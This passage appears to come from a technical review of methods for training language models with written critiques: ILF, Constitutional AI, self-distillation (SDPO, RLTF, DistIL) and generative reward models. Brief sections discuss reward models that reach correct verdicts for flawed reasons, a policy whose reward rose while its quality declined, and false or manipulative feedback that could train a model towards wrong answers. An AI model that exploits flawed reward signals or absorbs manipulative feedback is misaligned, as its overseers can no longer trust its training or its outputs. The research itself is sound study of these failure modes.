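| Best of five rewrites with the critique | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Person writes a new summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The standard errors are about two points. The people who wrote the new summaries had also written the critiques, which helps explain the 74%.

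In the first row, a refiner told only to write a better summary beat the original 59.4% of the time. With the critique, it won 63.9% of the time, so about two thirds of the gain over an even split came without any feedback. The remaining 4.5 points are only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so the critique's effect on overall quality is uncertain.

The critique had a much clearer effect on content. Refinements dealt with its main point 49.6% of the time when the refiner saw the critique, up from 30.8% when it didn't, but people did not like the resulting summaries much more. The refiner sometimes fixed the main problem without being told about it, presumably because a second look at a post often turns up something the first summary missed.

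In the 2022 pilot by Scheurer and colleagues, rewrites made without a critique won 50.3% of comparisons and rewrites made with one won 60.5%, so the critique appeared to account for the whole improvement. The two experiments used different prompts, posts and judges, and it is unclear which difference raised the baseline.

### What the policy gains

Better refinements are useful only if the policy learns to write such summaries itself. Scheurer and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 separately on refinements, paid writers' summaries, and initial summaries of the same 5,000 posts, then had people compare each model's summaries with those by paid writers. People preferred the model's summaries 31.3% of the time after training on refinements, 28.9% after training on the paid writers' summaries, and 27.3% after training on the initial summaries, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. With only 100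 posts, training on refinements and training on initial summaries both gave a 19.6% win rate.

Imitating refinements worked at least as well as imitating human summaries, which is surprising because judges clearly preferred the human summaries. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier for a model to imitate, and the policy trained on refinements did predict unseen refinements better than the policy trained on human summaries predicted unseen human summaries. However, the advantage may be smaller than it looks, since the two policies practically tied in a second round of judging, with win rates of 36.0% and 35.4%.

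None of these policies was trained on refinements written without a critique, so it is unclear how much of the four-point gain over the initial summaries came from the critiques and how much came from having a model rewrite its text several times and keeping the best attempt.

Chen and colleagues also finetuned GPT-3 to read a post and an initial summary, write a critique, and then write the refinement. This model won 26.1% of comparisons, compared with 36.0% for the model finetuned on refinements alone. They attribute the lower win rate to the difficulty of learning two tasks at once, and think more data or better settings might help.

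The evidence for repeating the loop is mixed. Chen and colleagues ran up to three rounds with 100 posts each, and compared the resulting models with ones trained on the same number of first-round refinements. When they kept finetuning one model from round to round, it won 49.4% of comparisons after two rounds and 50.9% after three, so repetition brought no benefit. When they instead trained a fresh GPT-3 on the pooled refinements from all rounds, it won 48.9% with two rounds and 55.6% with three. They tentatively suggest that later rounds produce better data, but that a model finetuned repeatedly forgets what it learned earlier. This doesn't explain why pooling two rounds of refinements didn't help.

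### Programs, where tests can judge the result

When the task is writing code, R can be observed by running the program. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to 974 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Each task has three unit tests, which run the program on an input and check the output. The reward is 1 if the program passes all three and 0 otherwise.

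The policy was CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. It wrote 30 programs for each task, and for 321 tasks none of them passed. For each of these, an annotator picked a wrong program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and corrected it with as few edits as possible. One task asked for the sum of the three smallest positive numbers in a list. The program sorted the list and added up the first three, which gives the wrong answer if the list contains zero or a negative number. The annotator explained this in the critique and corrected the program to remove those numbers before sorting.

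At first, CodeGen-Mono was poor at using critiques to fix programs. Given an incorrect program, a critique of it and one worked example, it produced a correct program 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct was 13.8%. This fell to 4.0% when the researchers gave each program a critique meant for another, so the model was using the critiques' content. The gap probably overstates how much a relevant critique helps compared with none, because an irrelevant critique can also mislead a model.

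The researchers then finetuned a separate copy of the model as the refiner, using 44 examples that each contained a wrong program, a critique and a human correction. Its success rate rose to 19% with one attempt and 47% with ten. With 30 attempts per task, it solved 61% of 128 tasks that the original model had failed 30 times. Using the unit tests as the selector, the researchers added one passing program from each solved task to the policy's training data, 78 programs in all.

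The test used 100 other tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes all the unit tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| What the policy trained on | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Annotators' corrections | 33% | 68% |
| ILF with the finetuned refiner | 36% | 68% |
| ILF with GPT-3.5 as refiner | 34% | 68% |
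| ILF with GPT-4 as refiner | 32% | 65% |

A gain of ten points from 78 short programs is large. But with so few test tasks, the three-point difference between ILF and the annotators' corrections is too small to show that the refiner's programs make better training data. Both beat MBPP's own solutions, which are also correct. Chen and colleagues found that CodeGen-Mono assigned low probability to more of the MBPP solutions, and suggest that a model learns more easily from a repaired version of its own code than from code in an unfamiliar style.

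The unit tests check whether a program works, not whether it follows the critique. In this version of ILF, the critique helps the refiner find working programs for tasks the policy could not solve. Results depend on who writes the critique, since critiques and refinements by an earlier OpenAI model led to pass@1 rates of only 19% to 25%. The refiner also succeeded less often when a critique covered more bugs, so Chen and colleagues suggest splitting such critiques up and making one correction at a time.

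*LETI* (2024), which tested a later method on the same benchmark, compared textual feedback with a simple right-or-wrong label for each program. With textual feedback, the model reached the same performance in less than half the training updates.

### Model-written critiques in Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a way to make an assistant less harmful in two phases. The first works much like ILF, except that a model writes the critiques. It starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which usually gives harmful answers to prompts that invite them. A model critiques each answer and revises it. For instance, if the assistant has explained how to break into a neighbour's house, the model could point out that this helps with a burglary and rewrite the answer as a refusal. Anthropic then finetuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

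This first phase prepares the model for the second, which is reinforcement learning from preference labels. A model again replaces the human judge, comparing pairs of answers using a list of written principles called the "constitution". Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the policy already shows at least occasionally. A policy that always gives harmful answers would have to find harmless ones by chance, so finetuning on revisions first gives it a better starting point and shortens the second phase. The critiques quickly change what kind of answer the policy gives, and the preference labels then refine those answers, which according to the paper improves performance significantly.

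### One model that critiques and revises

ILF uses critiques only during training. In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write critiques itself and use them each time it answers.

A team at Amazon collected 1,000 prompts with answers of mixed quality. People wrote about a quarter of the answers, and fairly weak models wrote the rest. Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, listed its good and bad points, and rewrote it. Their critiques had to be more specific than "the response is flawed", and the rewrite could change only what the critique mentioned. The researchers then finetuned open models on the full sequence of prompt, answer, critique and revision. The resulting models can critique and revise their own answers or someone else's, or revise an answer using a person's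 critique.

To find out which parts of the sequence mattered, they trained versions with some parts left out and compared the final answers to 486 prompts:

| Comparison | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and revision, against revision only | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer, critique and revision, against revision only | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Answer, critique and revision, against answer and revision | 54.0% | 56.9% |

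Much as in the summary experiment, writing a draft and then a second version helped considerably, and adding a critique in between helped a little more. This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-3 did worse when it also had to write the critique. The two experiments differ in the starting model, the tasks and the critiques, so we can't tell from them when writing a critique first is worthwhile.

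The best model was a version of Falcon-40B, an open model that was weaker overall than ChatGPT. Even so, GPT-4 preferred the model's revisions of ChatGPT's answers to the originals 56.6% of the time, and human judges preferred them 58.2% of the time. After five rounds of revision, GPT-4 preferred the revised answers 65.9% of the time. The test had only 80 prompts, and the model did poorly on mathematics and code, which its training data did not cover.

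These gains require extra computation for every answer, because the model has to write a draft, a critique and a revision. ILF avoids the extra steps by training the policy to give the improved answer directly. Jin and colleagues suggest that revised answers could be used to train a new model, which would make their method similar to ILF.

### What stronger models have changed

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and some of the reported difficulties have largely gone. The word-removal results are for GPT-3, but current assistants make such edits routinely. The separately trained refiner for code was unnecessary by the time of the 2024 paper. Prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two worked examples, without further training, led to policies about as good as those from the finetuned refiner.

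Jin and colleagues found that, as of 2023, models were worse at identifying what was wrong with an answer than at correcting it. They tested the two skills separately on 551 answers with known faults, with ChatGPT grading on a scale of 1 to 5. Their best model scored 4.9 for following a detailed critique but only 3.2 for writing one that identified the fault. ChatGPT itself scored 4.99 and 3.7.

A better refiner should also make the baseline without feedback harder to beat, because it can find more of an answer's faults by itself. Pointing out that a summary omits the main point would then add little, but a critique would still help if it supplied information the model cannot work out from the post. For example, it could explain that the person asking already knows how to dress for the beach and wants to know what to talk about.

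## How do newer training methods use the text of a critique?

In ILF, the policy never sees the critique. A more direct approach is to let the model answer, show it the critique, let it answer again, and reward both attempts. But this can teach a model to revise well without teaching it to answer well the first time. Users usually want a good first answer, which the model has to write before there is any critique.

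Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, encountered this problem with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. In one version, Llama answered each problem once. In the other, it tried again after a much larger model critiqued its first answer. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, its first answers were correct 37.3% of the time after single-attempt training and 35.2% after two-attempt training. On shortest-path problems, the figures were 38.5% and 38.4%. One puzzle, Binary Matrix, was an exception, with two-attempt training raising first-answer accuracy from 12.5% to 95%.

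The second attempt responds to a longer prompt that includes the first answer and its critique, so rewarding that attempt changes how the model responds to the longer prompt. Its answers to the original prompt improve only if the improvement carries over through the shared parameters, as it apparently did for Binary Matrix. The methods below use the critique to change the first answer directly.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

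One solution is to make the comment part of the prompt. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, collect answers and comments on them, then train the model to produce each answer from the original prompt and the comment on that answer. In the beach example, the model would receive "It leaves out that this is his first ever date", followed by the post, and learn to write summary B. Bad answers are useful training data because the model learns what kind of answer each comment describes. After training, the model receives a favourable comment with every new prompt and writes an answer that fits the praise. Luo and colleagues call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy.

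Bayes' rule gives the distribution that this training aims for:

P(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

Here x is the prompt, o an answer and c a comment. The first factor is the probability that the starting model writes the answer, and the second is the probability that the judge makes this comment about it. Suppose the starting model writes only summaries A and B, and the comment is "clear and complete":

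| Summary | Starting model writes it | Judge calls it "clear and complete" | Product | Probability given the praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 69% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31% |

Asking the model for a response that would earn praise raises A's probability from 20% to 69%. The resulting distribution also maximizes the KL-penalized objective from preference training when β = 1 and the reward is the log-probability of the praise. Nobody can calculate that probability for a human judge, but training needs only examples of the judge's comments.

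The formula can only reweight what the starting model already writes. If that model wrote A just 1% of the time, conditioning on praise would raise its probability to only 8%. Luo and colleagues therefore add an online stage. The policy answers new prompts conditioned on praise, the judge comments on the answers, and the policy is trained on each answer together with the comment it actually received. If the policy was asked for a "correct and clear" answer and wrote a wrong one, it learns to associate that answer with criticism. The next round starts from the updated policy.

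Most of the improvement came from this second, online stage. With GPT-5-nano as the judge and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 27.0% before training, 28.8% after the offline stage and 38.7% after the online stage.

The model learned to use the comments. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 68.5% when conditioned on praise and 17.1% when conditioned on harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% for the starting model. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, the model included code in 74.3% of its answers. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, given the same comments as instructions, scored between 76% and 78% regardless of the comment.

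Praise can also reinforce the wrong quality. When the favourable comments included remarks such as "concise", answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, probably because short answers were praised for brevity and training on them made the next answers even shorter. Removing comments about length solved the problem. The style of the comments mattered less. Replacing a professional reviewer's style with a casual user's lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, though GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment.

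Two earlier methods, Chain of Hindsight and ALT, also included the feedback in the model's context during training. Tayal and colleagues contrast ALT with ILF on this point, because seeing the critique during training lets the model learn how particular criticisms relate to particular corrections.

### Scoring the first answer again

Self-distillation doesn't need praise in the prompt. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, one model has two roles. As the student, it answers the prompt. As the "self-teacher", it gets the prompt and the feedback, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the answer the student already gave. It doesn't write a new answer, so this step is much faster than generating text. The training signal for each token is

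log π(token | prompt, feedback) − log π(token | prompt)

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. A negative value means that the feedback makes the token look like a mistake, and training lowers its probability. A positive value raises it.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give an example in which a user asks whether water is wet and wants "YES or NO" as the answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are illustrative:

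| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| The comma after "YES" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| Ending the answer after "YES" | 0.35 | 0.96 | +1.0 |

The user never mentioned the comma, but the model infers from the complaint that the answer should have ended there. The signal is strongest where the answer went wrong, whereas GRPO would give every token in the answer the same weight, including the correct "YES". The last row shows a token the model did not write. SDPO can include such alternatives by comparing the student's and self-teacher's distributions over possible next tokens, not just the probabilities of the token the student chose. Its loss is the KL divergence between these distributions, summed over the answer. Training holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed at each update, since the model could otherwise reduce the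 loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues show the same effect with a real model, Qwen3-8B. When asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model wrote one that included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher's probabilities dropped mainly at the part of the code that set the end of the range, although it had not seen a corrected program. Irrelevant replies have little effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a case in which a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, and the signal was close to zero throughout the email.

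Hübotter and colleagues ran ablations of SDPO, removing or changing one component at a time, on recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy was highest when the signal covered the 100 most likely tokens at each position, lower when it covered only the most likely one, and lowest when every token in an answer received the average signal. This last version still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even when the signal didn't locate the mistake.

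The self-teacher also has to change slowly. When it always used the student's latest parameters, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Freezing the self-teacher at its initial parameters gave 48.8%, and updating it slowly toward the student's parameters gave 49% to 51%.

Another ablation varied the self-teacher's input. The "correct program" in the table is one the student generated in another attempt at the same problem, when one existed.

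| Feedback | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct program | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The untrained student scored 27.9%, so error messages were useful by themselves. But the best result also required correct programs, which are demonstrations rather than language feedback. Adding the failed attempt made the results worse because the self-teacher tended to repeat it.

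### Training on second attempts

Song and colleagues also use self-distillation, but they have the model write a second answer after reading the critique. Their method, RLTF-SD (reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation), then trains the model to give that second answer to the original prompt. This resembles ILF, except that the model writes its own refinements throughout training and learns from both failed and successful ones.

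To do this, RLTF-SD weights each second answer by its reward minus a baseline. An answer above the baseline becomes more likely, and one below it becomes less likely. GRPO would use the average reward of the group, which here would be the average over second attempts. This fails when critiques work well. Suppose a reward of 1 means correct and 0 means wrong, 95% of second attempts are correct, and each group has eight of them. The chance that all eight get the same reward is

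0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸ ≈ 0.66

In 66% of groups, every answer's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them, even if its first answers are poor. RLTF-SD instead uses the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline. If two of eight first attempts were correct, the baseline is 0.25, so each correct second attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. When all the second attempts are correct, they still provide a training signal unless all the first attempts were correct too.

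A second difficulty is that the model wrote the second answers with a critique in its context and might be very unlikely to write them without one. Importance sampling, as in ILF's derivation, could correct for this, but the ratio of the two probabilities compounds over tokens. If each token of a 200-token answer is only 10% less likely without the critique, the whole answer is more than a billion times less likely. A few answers would then dominate training. Song and colleagues got better and more stable results by dropping the correction, which introduces some bias.

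On both the logic puzzles and the mathematics problems, RLTF-SD did worse when the full critique was replaced with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. It also did worse when it learned only from successful second attempts, as ILF does with programs, than when it used the baseline.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that RLTF-SD trains on a second answer even though the critique describes the first, and that it needs an extra generation for each example. SDPO trains on the first answer, so it can only adjust the tokens along the path that answer took, whereas a second answer can contain a whole new solution. Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with imitation of the self-teacher's successful new programs, and SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy on the programming problems while imitation reached 42.7%. However, the comparison isn't a test of RLTF-SD,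 because the imitation used programs from the initial self-teacher and had no baseline.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a model's second attempts to improve its first answers, and also rewards the model for revising well when it has feedback.

### Learning to write the critique

The other method from Song and colleagues, RLTF-FM (for "feedback modeling"), trains the model to predict the critique. The model reads the post and summary B, and learns to write "It leaves out that this is his first ever date." This extra objective is

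loss = −log π(critique | prompt, answer)

and it runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the two attempts. It revives the idea behind Weston's forward prediction.

Learning to write critiques can improve a model's answers because the same network does both tasks. To predict what a judge will criticize, the model has to represent the qualities that make an answer good or bad, and it can use the same representations when it answers. Critiques also provide a training signal when successes are rare. A model that solves 1% of problems has to write about 100 answers for each success, but it can learn from a critique of every failure. Song and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a simplified model trained on a fixed set of answers. In that setting, rewards alone can leave some useful features of the representation almost unchanged early in training, while critiques can improve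 those features if they cover enough different faults.

RLTF-FM gave better first answers than RLTF-SD on all three kinds of puzzle, for instance 88.0% against 80.2% on those about truth-tellers and liars. RLTF-SD did better on both creative writing benchmarks. A model trained with RLTF-FM can also criticize its own work. Letting it write a critique and try again improved its answers further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

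### Can learning from a better teacher make a model worse?

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove that a small SDPO update can lower the student's reward even when the self-teacher earns a higher average reward than the student. Self-distillation is appealing because the self-teacher has more information than the student, but this result shows that moving the student towards the self-teacher does not always help.

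Their counterexample has three possible answers: excellent, mediocre and bad. The table shows it with illustrative probabilities. The fifth column shows the result of a small step on SDPO's objective. The step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher / student)^0.1, then rescales them to add up to 100%.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After an SDPO step | After a DistIL step |
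|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 69% | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 48.6% | 54.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 30% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.695 | 0.391 | 0.430 |

The teacher is much better than the student, but both are equally likely to give the bad answer. The student gives the mediocre answer 60 times as often as the teacher does, so the SDPO step sharply reduces that answer's probability. Rescaling then spreads the lost probability over the other two answers, and the bad answer gains more than the excellent one.

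The remedy, called DistIL, replaces SDPO's KL divergence with forward cross-entropy, which averages −log π(token) over the teacher's distribution instead of the student's. A small step then moves the student's distribution in a straight line towards the teacher's. In the last column, the student moves a tenth of the way, and its average reward rises by a tenth of the gap between its reward and the teacher's. The reward is guaranteed to rise only if the teacher is better on average and the student can represent the change. DistIL can also learn from samples of the teacher's output alone, so the teacher could be a person or a model whose probabilities are hidden.

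The counterexample concerns a single step. If the teacher stayed fixed and the student could copy it exactly, both objectives would eventually produce the same model. But the self-teacher usually changes along with the student, so a step in the wrong direction may matter more in practice than in the example.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that SDPO can miss the delayed effects of early tokens. Suppose a summary opens with a long description of the cycling route and then has no room for the first date. The student's and teacher's predictions may match on the opening words and differ only near the end, where the omission becomes clear. SDPO adjusts the tokens where the predictions differ but doesn't account for the earlier choice that led to the difference. In a two-step problem that Agrawal and colleagues constructed, training with only this local signal stays at an average reward of 1/3,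 while the full gradient reaches 2/5. DistIL therefore adds a term that penalizes a token for the differences in predictions that follow it.

On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems and SDPO solved 46.7%. The difference is small, and because DistIL makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, raise a separate objection to the log-ratio itself. It gives a stronger signal to a token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 (a log-ratio of 0.69) than to one that rises from 0.40 to 0.60 (0.41), so an unlikely token can get more reinforcement than the one the feedback clearly supports. They instead divide the increase by how far the probability could still have risen, which gives 0.01 and 0.33. They also compare the teacher's predictions with and without the feedback.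 This removes the teacher's habits of phrasing or formatting, which have nothing to do with the critique but which direct matching can pass on.

The student can also learn to sound as certain as a teacher that has more information. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found this in mathematics. A self-teacher with detailed information about the solution expresses less doubt, and training on its predictions made the student express less doubt too. This helped on problems like those in training, but performance fell by as much as 40% on unfamiliar ones, where it is useful to notice uncertainty and change course.

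### When the model misreads the critique, or the critique is wrong

The methods differ in how they rely on the model's understanding of critiques, which affects how much damage a wrong critique can do. MulFeRL, in the last row, is a more cautious method.

| Method | What the model must do with a critique | What happens if the critique is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditional policy | Learn which comments go with which answers | Random praise has no effect on average, but consistent praise for bad answers makes them more likely |
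| SDPO | Judge each token of its own answer | The mistake goes straight into the training signal |
| RLTF-SD | Write a better second answer | Bad second answers become less likely, provided the reward is right |
| RLTF-FM | Predict the critique | The model learns to write the wrong critique, while the rewards for its answers are unaffected |
| MulFeRL | Solve a problem it has just failed | Training ignores the problem unless a checker accepts a new answer |

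Developers can test in advance whether a model understands a critique well enough to learn from it through self-distillation. If seeing the critique doesn't improve the model's answers, it has little to learn this way. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy on programming problems rose when it was given extra information, before any training. Across six kinds of extra information with Qwen3-8B, this initial gain explained about 95% of the variation in how much the model improved after training. Each point of initial gain corresponded to about 1.5 points of final improvement. The figure was about 0.7 points for Olmo 3 7B, so developers would have to estimate the relationship for each model.

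Weak models often fail this test. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage grew with model size, and that it did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. The feedback can also be hard to use. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that an error message usually shows that a program failed but not which decision caused the failure. When the self-teacher first traced the failure to the reasoning behind it, the model recovered much of the accuracy that training on raw messages had lost.

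Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, instead train the self-teacher to interpret critiques. Given the critique, the teacher learns to make successful answers more probable and failed ones less probable, and the student then learns from the improved teacher. The method then depends less on the model's initial ability to interpret feedback, but it requires a way to tell which answers succeeded. On difficult mathematics, and with models that had little prior training in following instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning still worked better in the end.

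A model that understands a critique can still be misled if the critique is false. Suppose the user in the earlier example had replied, "Wrong, water is not wet." A model that accepted this would give "YES" a lower probability, and SDPO would train it to answer "NO". Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model. A critic's lack of knowledge can also cause harm. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which tutor models relatively weak in a subject were more likely to turn a correct first attempt into a wrong one.

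Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* that standard self-distillation treats feedback as infallible. Their method, FIRE, limits how far any update can move the student model. If an update exceeds the limit, FIRE removes each part of the feedback in turn to measure how much the update changes, then reduces the influence of the parts that change it most. This made training more stable. But a part can have a large influence because it is right, so FIRE limits the damage from false criticism without identifying which criticism is false. FIRE also uses a checker to find answers that are already correct, and doesn't apply the feedback to those.

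*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker a larger role. The model first makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem. If some succeed and some fail, training uses ordinary GRPO without a critique. If all eight fail, GPT-4o critiques them, and the model makes eight new attempts with the critique in view. This step can happen up to twice. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with one another. If all of them succeed, GRPO has nothing to compare, so a different loss contrasts them with the failed attempts from the previous round. If all of them still fail after the second round, training skips the problem. A wrong critique can therefore waste computation, but it cannot make an answer count as correct.

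In ablations with Qwen2.5-7B, each component improved accuracy. The full method scored 78.7% on the benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 70.8% without the critiques and new attempts, and to 76.1% without the loss that compares rounds. It fell to 77.7% when the critique was in the ordinary prompt instead of a reserved slot within the model's reasoning.

The quality of the critic still mattered, because the checker stops bad critiques from leading to rewards for wrong answers but can't make those critiques useful. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 61.3% with critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 65.6% with critiques from the policy's own starting model, and 68.4% with critiques from GPT-4o.

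MulFeRL updates the policy with the critique still in context, much like the two-attempt training that barely helped Llama on most puzzles. Yet MulFeRL's models gave better first answers without any critique. MulFeRL uses critiques only on problems where every attempt failed, and the experiments also use different models and tasks, so it is unclear why the results differ.

This protection requires a program that can verify the answer, and no such program exists for the beach summary. A developer could have a language model score the second attempts, as Song and colleagues did for creative writing, but a scorer that shares the critic's mistakes would give high scores to the bad revisions those mistakes cause.

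## Can written reasons teach a reward model to judge for the right reasons?

For tasks like the beach summary, where no program can check the answer, training depends on a reward model. A generative reward model compares two answers by writing a critique of both and then naming the better one. Most developers supervise only the verdict, though they could supervise the critique too. They train the model with reinforcement learning and reward it whenever its verdict matches the label.

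### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A human critic preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. A reward model also chose the first, but its critique called both answers factually correct and praised the first for its structure. Training on the label alone gives this output full reward, so GRPO makes every token in it more likely, including the false statement that both answers are correct.

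With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right without identifying the real reason for the preference. Suppose it identifies the reason on 60 pairs out of 100 and picks at random on the other 40. It gets about 80 verdicts right, and about 20 of those are lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are rare on open mathematics problems because there are so many possible answers. To avoid them, developers usually remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from mathematics training data or turn them into open questions, but they can't do that with pairwise comparisons.

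Wang and colleagues measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset that includes people's written reasons for their preferences. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points overlapped too little with those of the human critique. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many flawed critiques guessing alone would produce. It assumes that a model is always right when it finds the reason and otherwise guesses at random, so that it guesses right as often as wrong.

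| Model | Verdicts that were correct | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | Expected from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 24% |
| RM-R1, a 7B reward model | 65.0% | 44.2% | 54% |

The third column gives percentages of correct verdicts, not of all verdicts. About 21% of all Gemini's verdicts were correct but had flawed critiques. On 500 mathematics problems, by contrast, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model.

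Gemini and Claude gave flawed critiques more often than guessing would explain. They may have relied on qualities that merely accompany good answers, or given valid reasons that the human critic didn't mention. RM-R1 gave flawed critiques less often than expected from guessing, so some of its wrong verdicts were probably consistent errors rather than unlucky guesses.

Training on labels can make this worse. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as reward models, once with a reward for the correct verdict alone and once with a reward only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. Gemini 3 Pro decided whether the reasons were right by checking them against a reference critique. These are the results on HelpSteer3:

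| Model and training | Verdicts that were correct | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, labels only | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, labels and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, labels only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, labels and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Training on labels alone made the larger model slightly more accurate but worsened its critiques. Supervising the reasons greatly improved both models' critiques but barely changed how often their verdicts were right.

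Better critiques may still matter once a policy starts to optimize against the reward model. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy separately with two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks was nearly identical. On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had flawed critiques, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The two reward models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't show that the flawed critiques caused the decline.

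### Rewarding overlap with a human critique

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, gives the reward model a bonus when its critique makes the same main points as a person's. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, lists the points in each critique that could justify the choice by themselves. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, that error is the only point that counts. GPT-5-mini then matches points between the two lists. Matching points must concern the same answer and take the same side, so praise for answer A's detail doesn't match praise for answer B's.

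The score is F1, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of the model's points that match) with recall (the share of the human's points that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a person prefers beach summary A because it says this is the man's first date and mentions that he is nervous. The reward model also prefers A, but its reasons are the first date, better organization and easier reading. One of its three reasons matches the person's, so precision is 1/3. It found one of the person's two reasons, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. If it had given the man's nervousness as a reason instead of the organization, precision would be 2/3, recall 1 and F1 0.8.

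A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0, and a right verdict gets 1, plus a fixed bonus if F1 is above 0.5, so only the second critique would get the bonus. Wrong verdicts never get it because they almost always came with flawed critiques, and a high score for such a critique would usually be a mistake. When Wang and colleagues gave the bonus regardless of the verdict, critique scores stagnated or fell late in training.

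They chose this scoring rule using only 49 critiques that they had labelled correct or incorrect themselves. Asking GPT-5-mini directly whether a critique was right gave the correct answer for 24 of the 49, no better than chance. Comparing main points with the human critique gave the correct answer for 42 (85.7%, with a standard error of about five percentage points). Asking directly was also less accurate with the other two models they tried. They used the same 49 critiques to compare 21 combinations of model and scoring rule, so the accuracy of the chosen combination may be slightly overstated.

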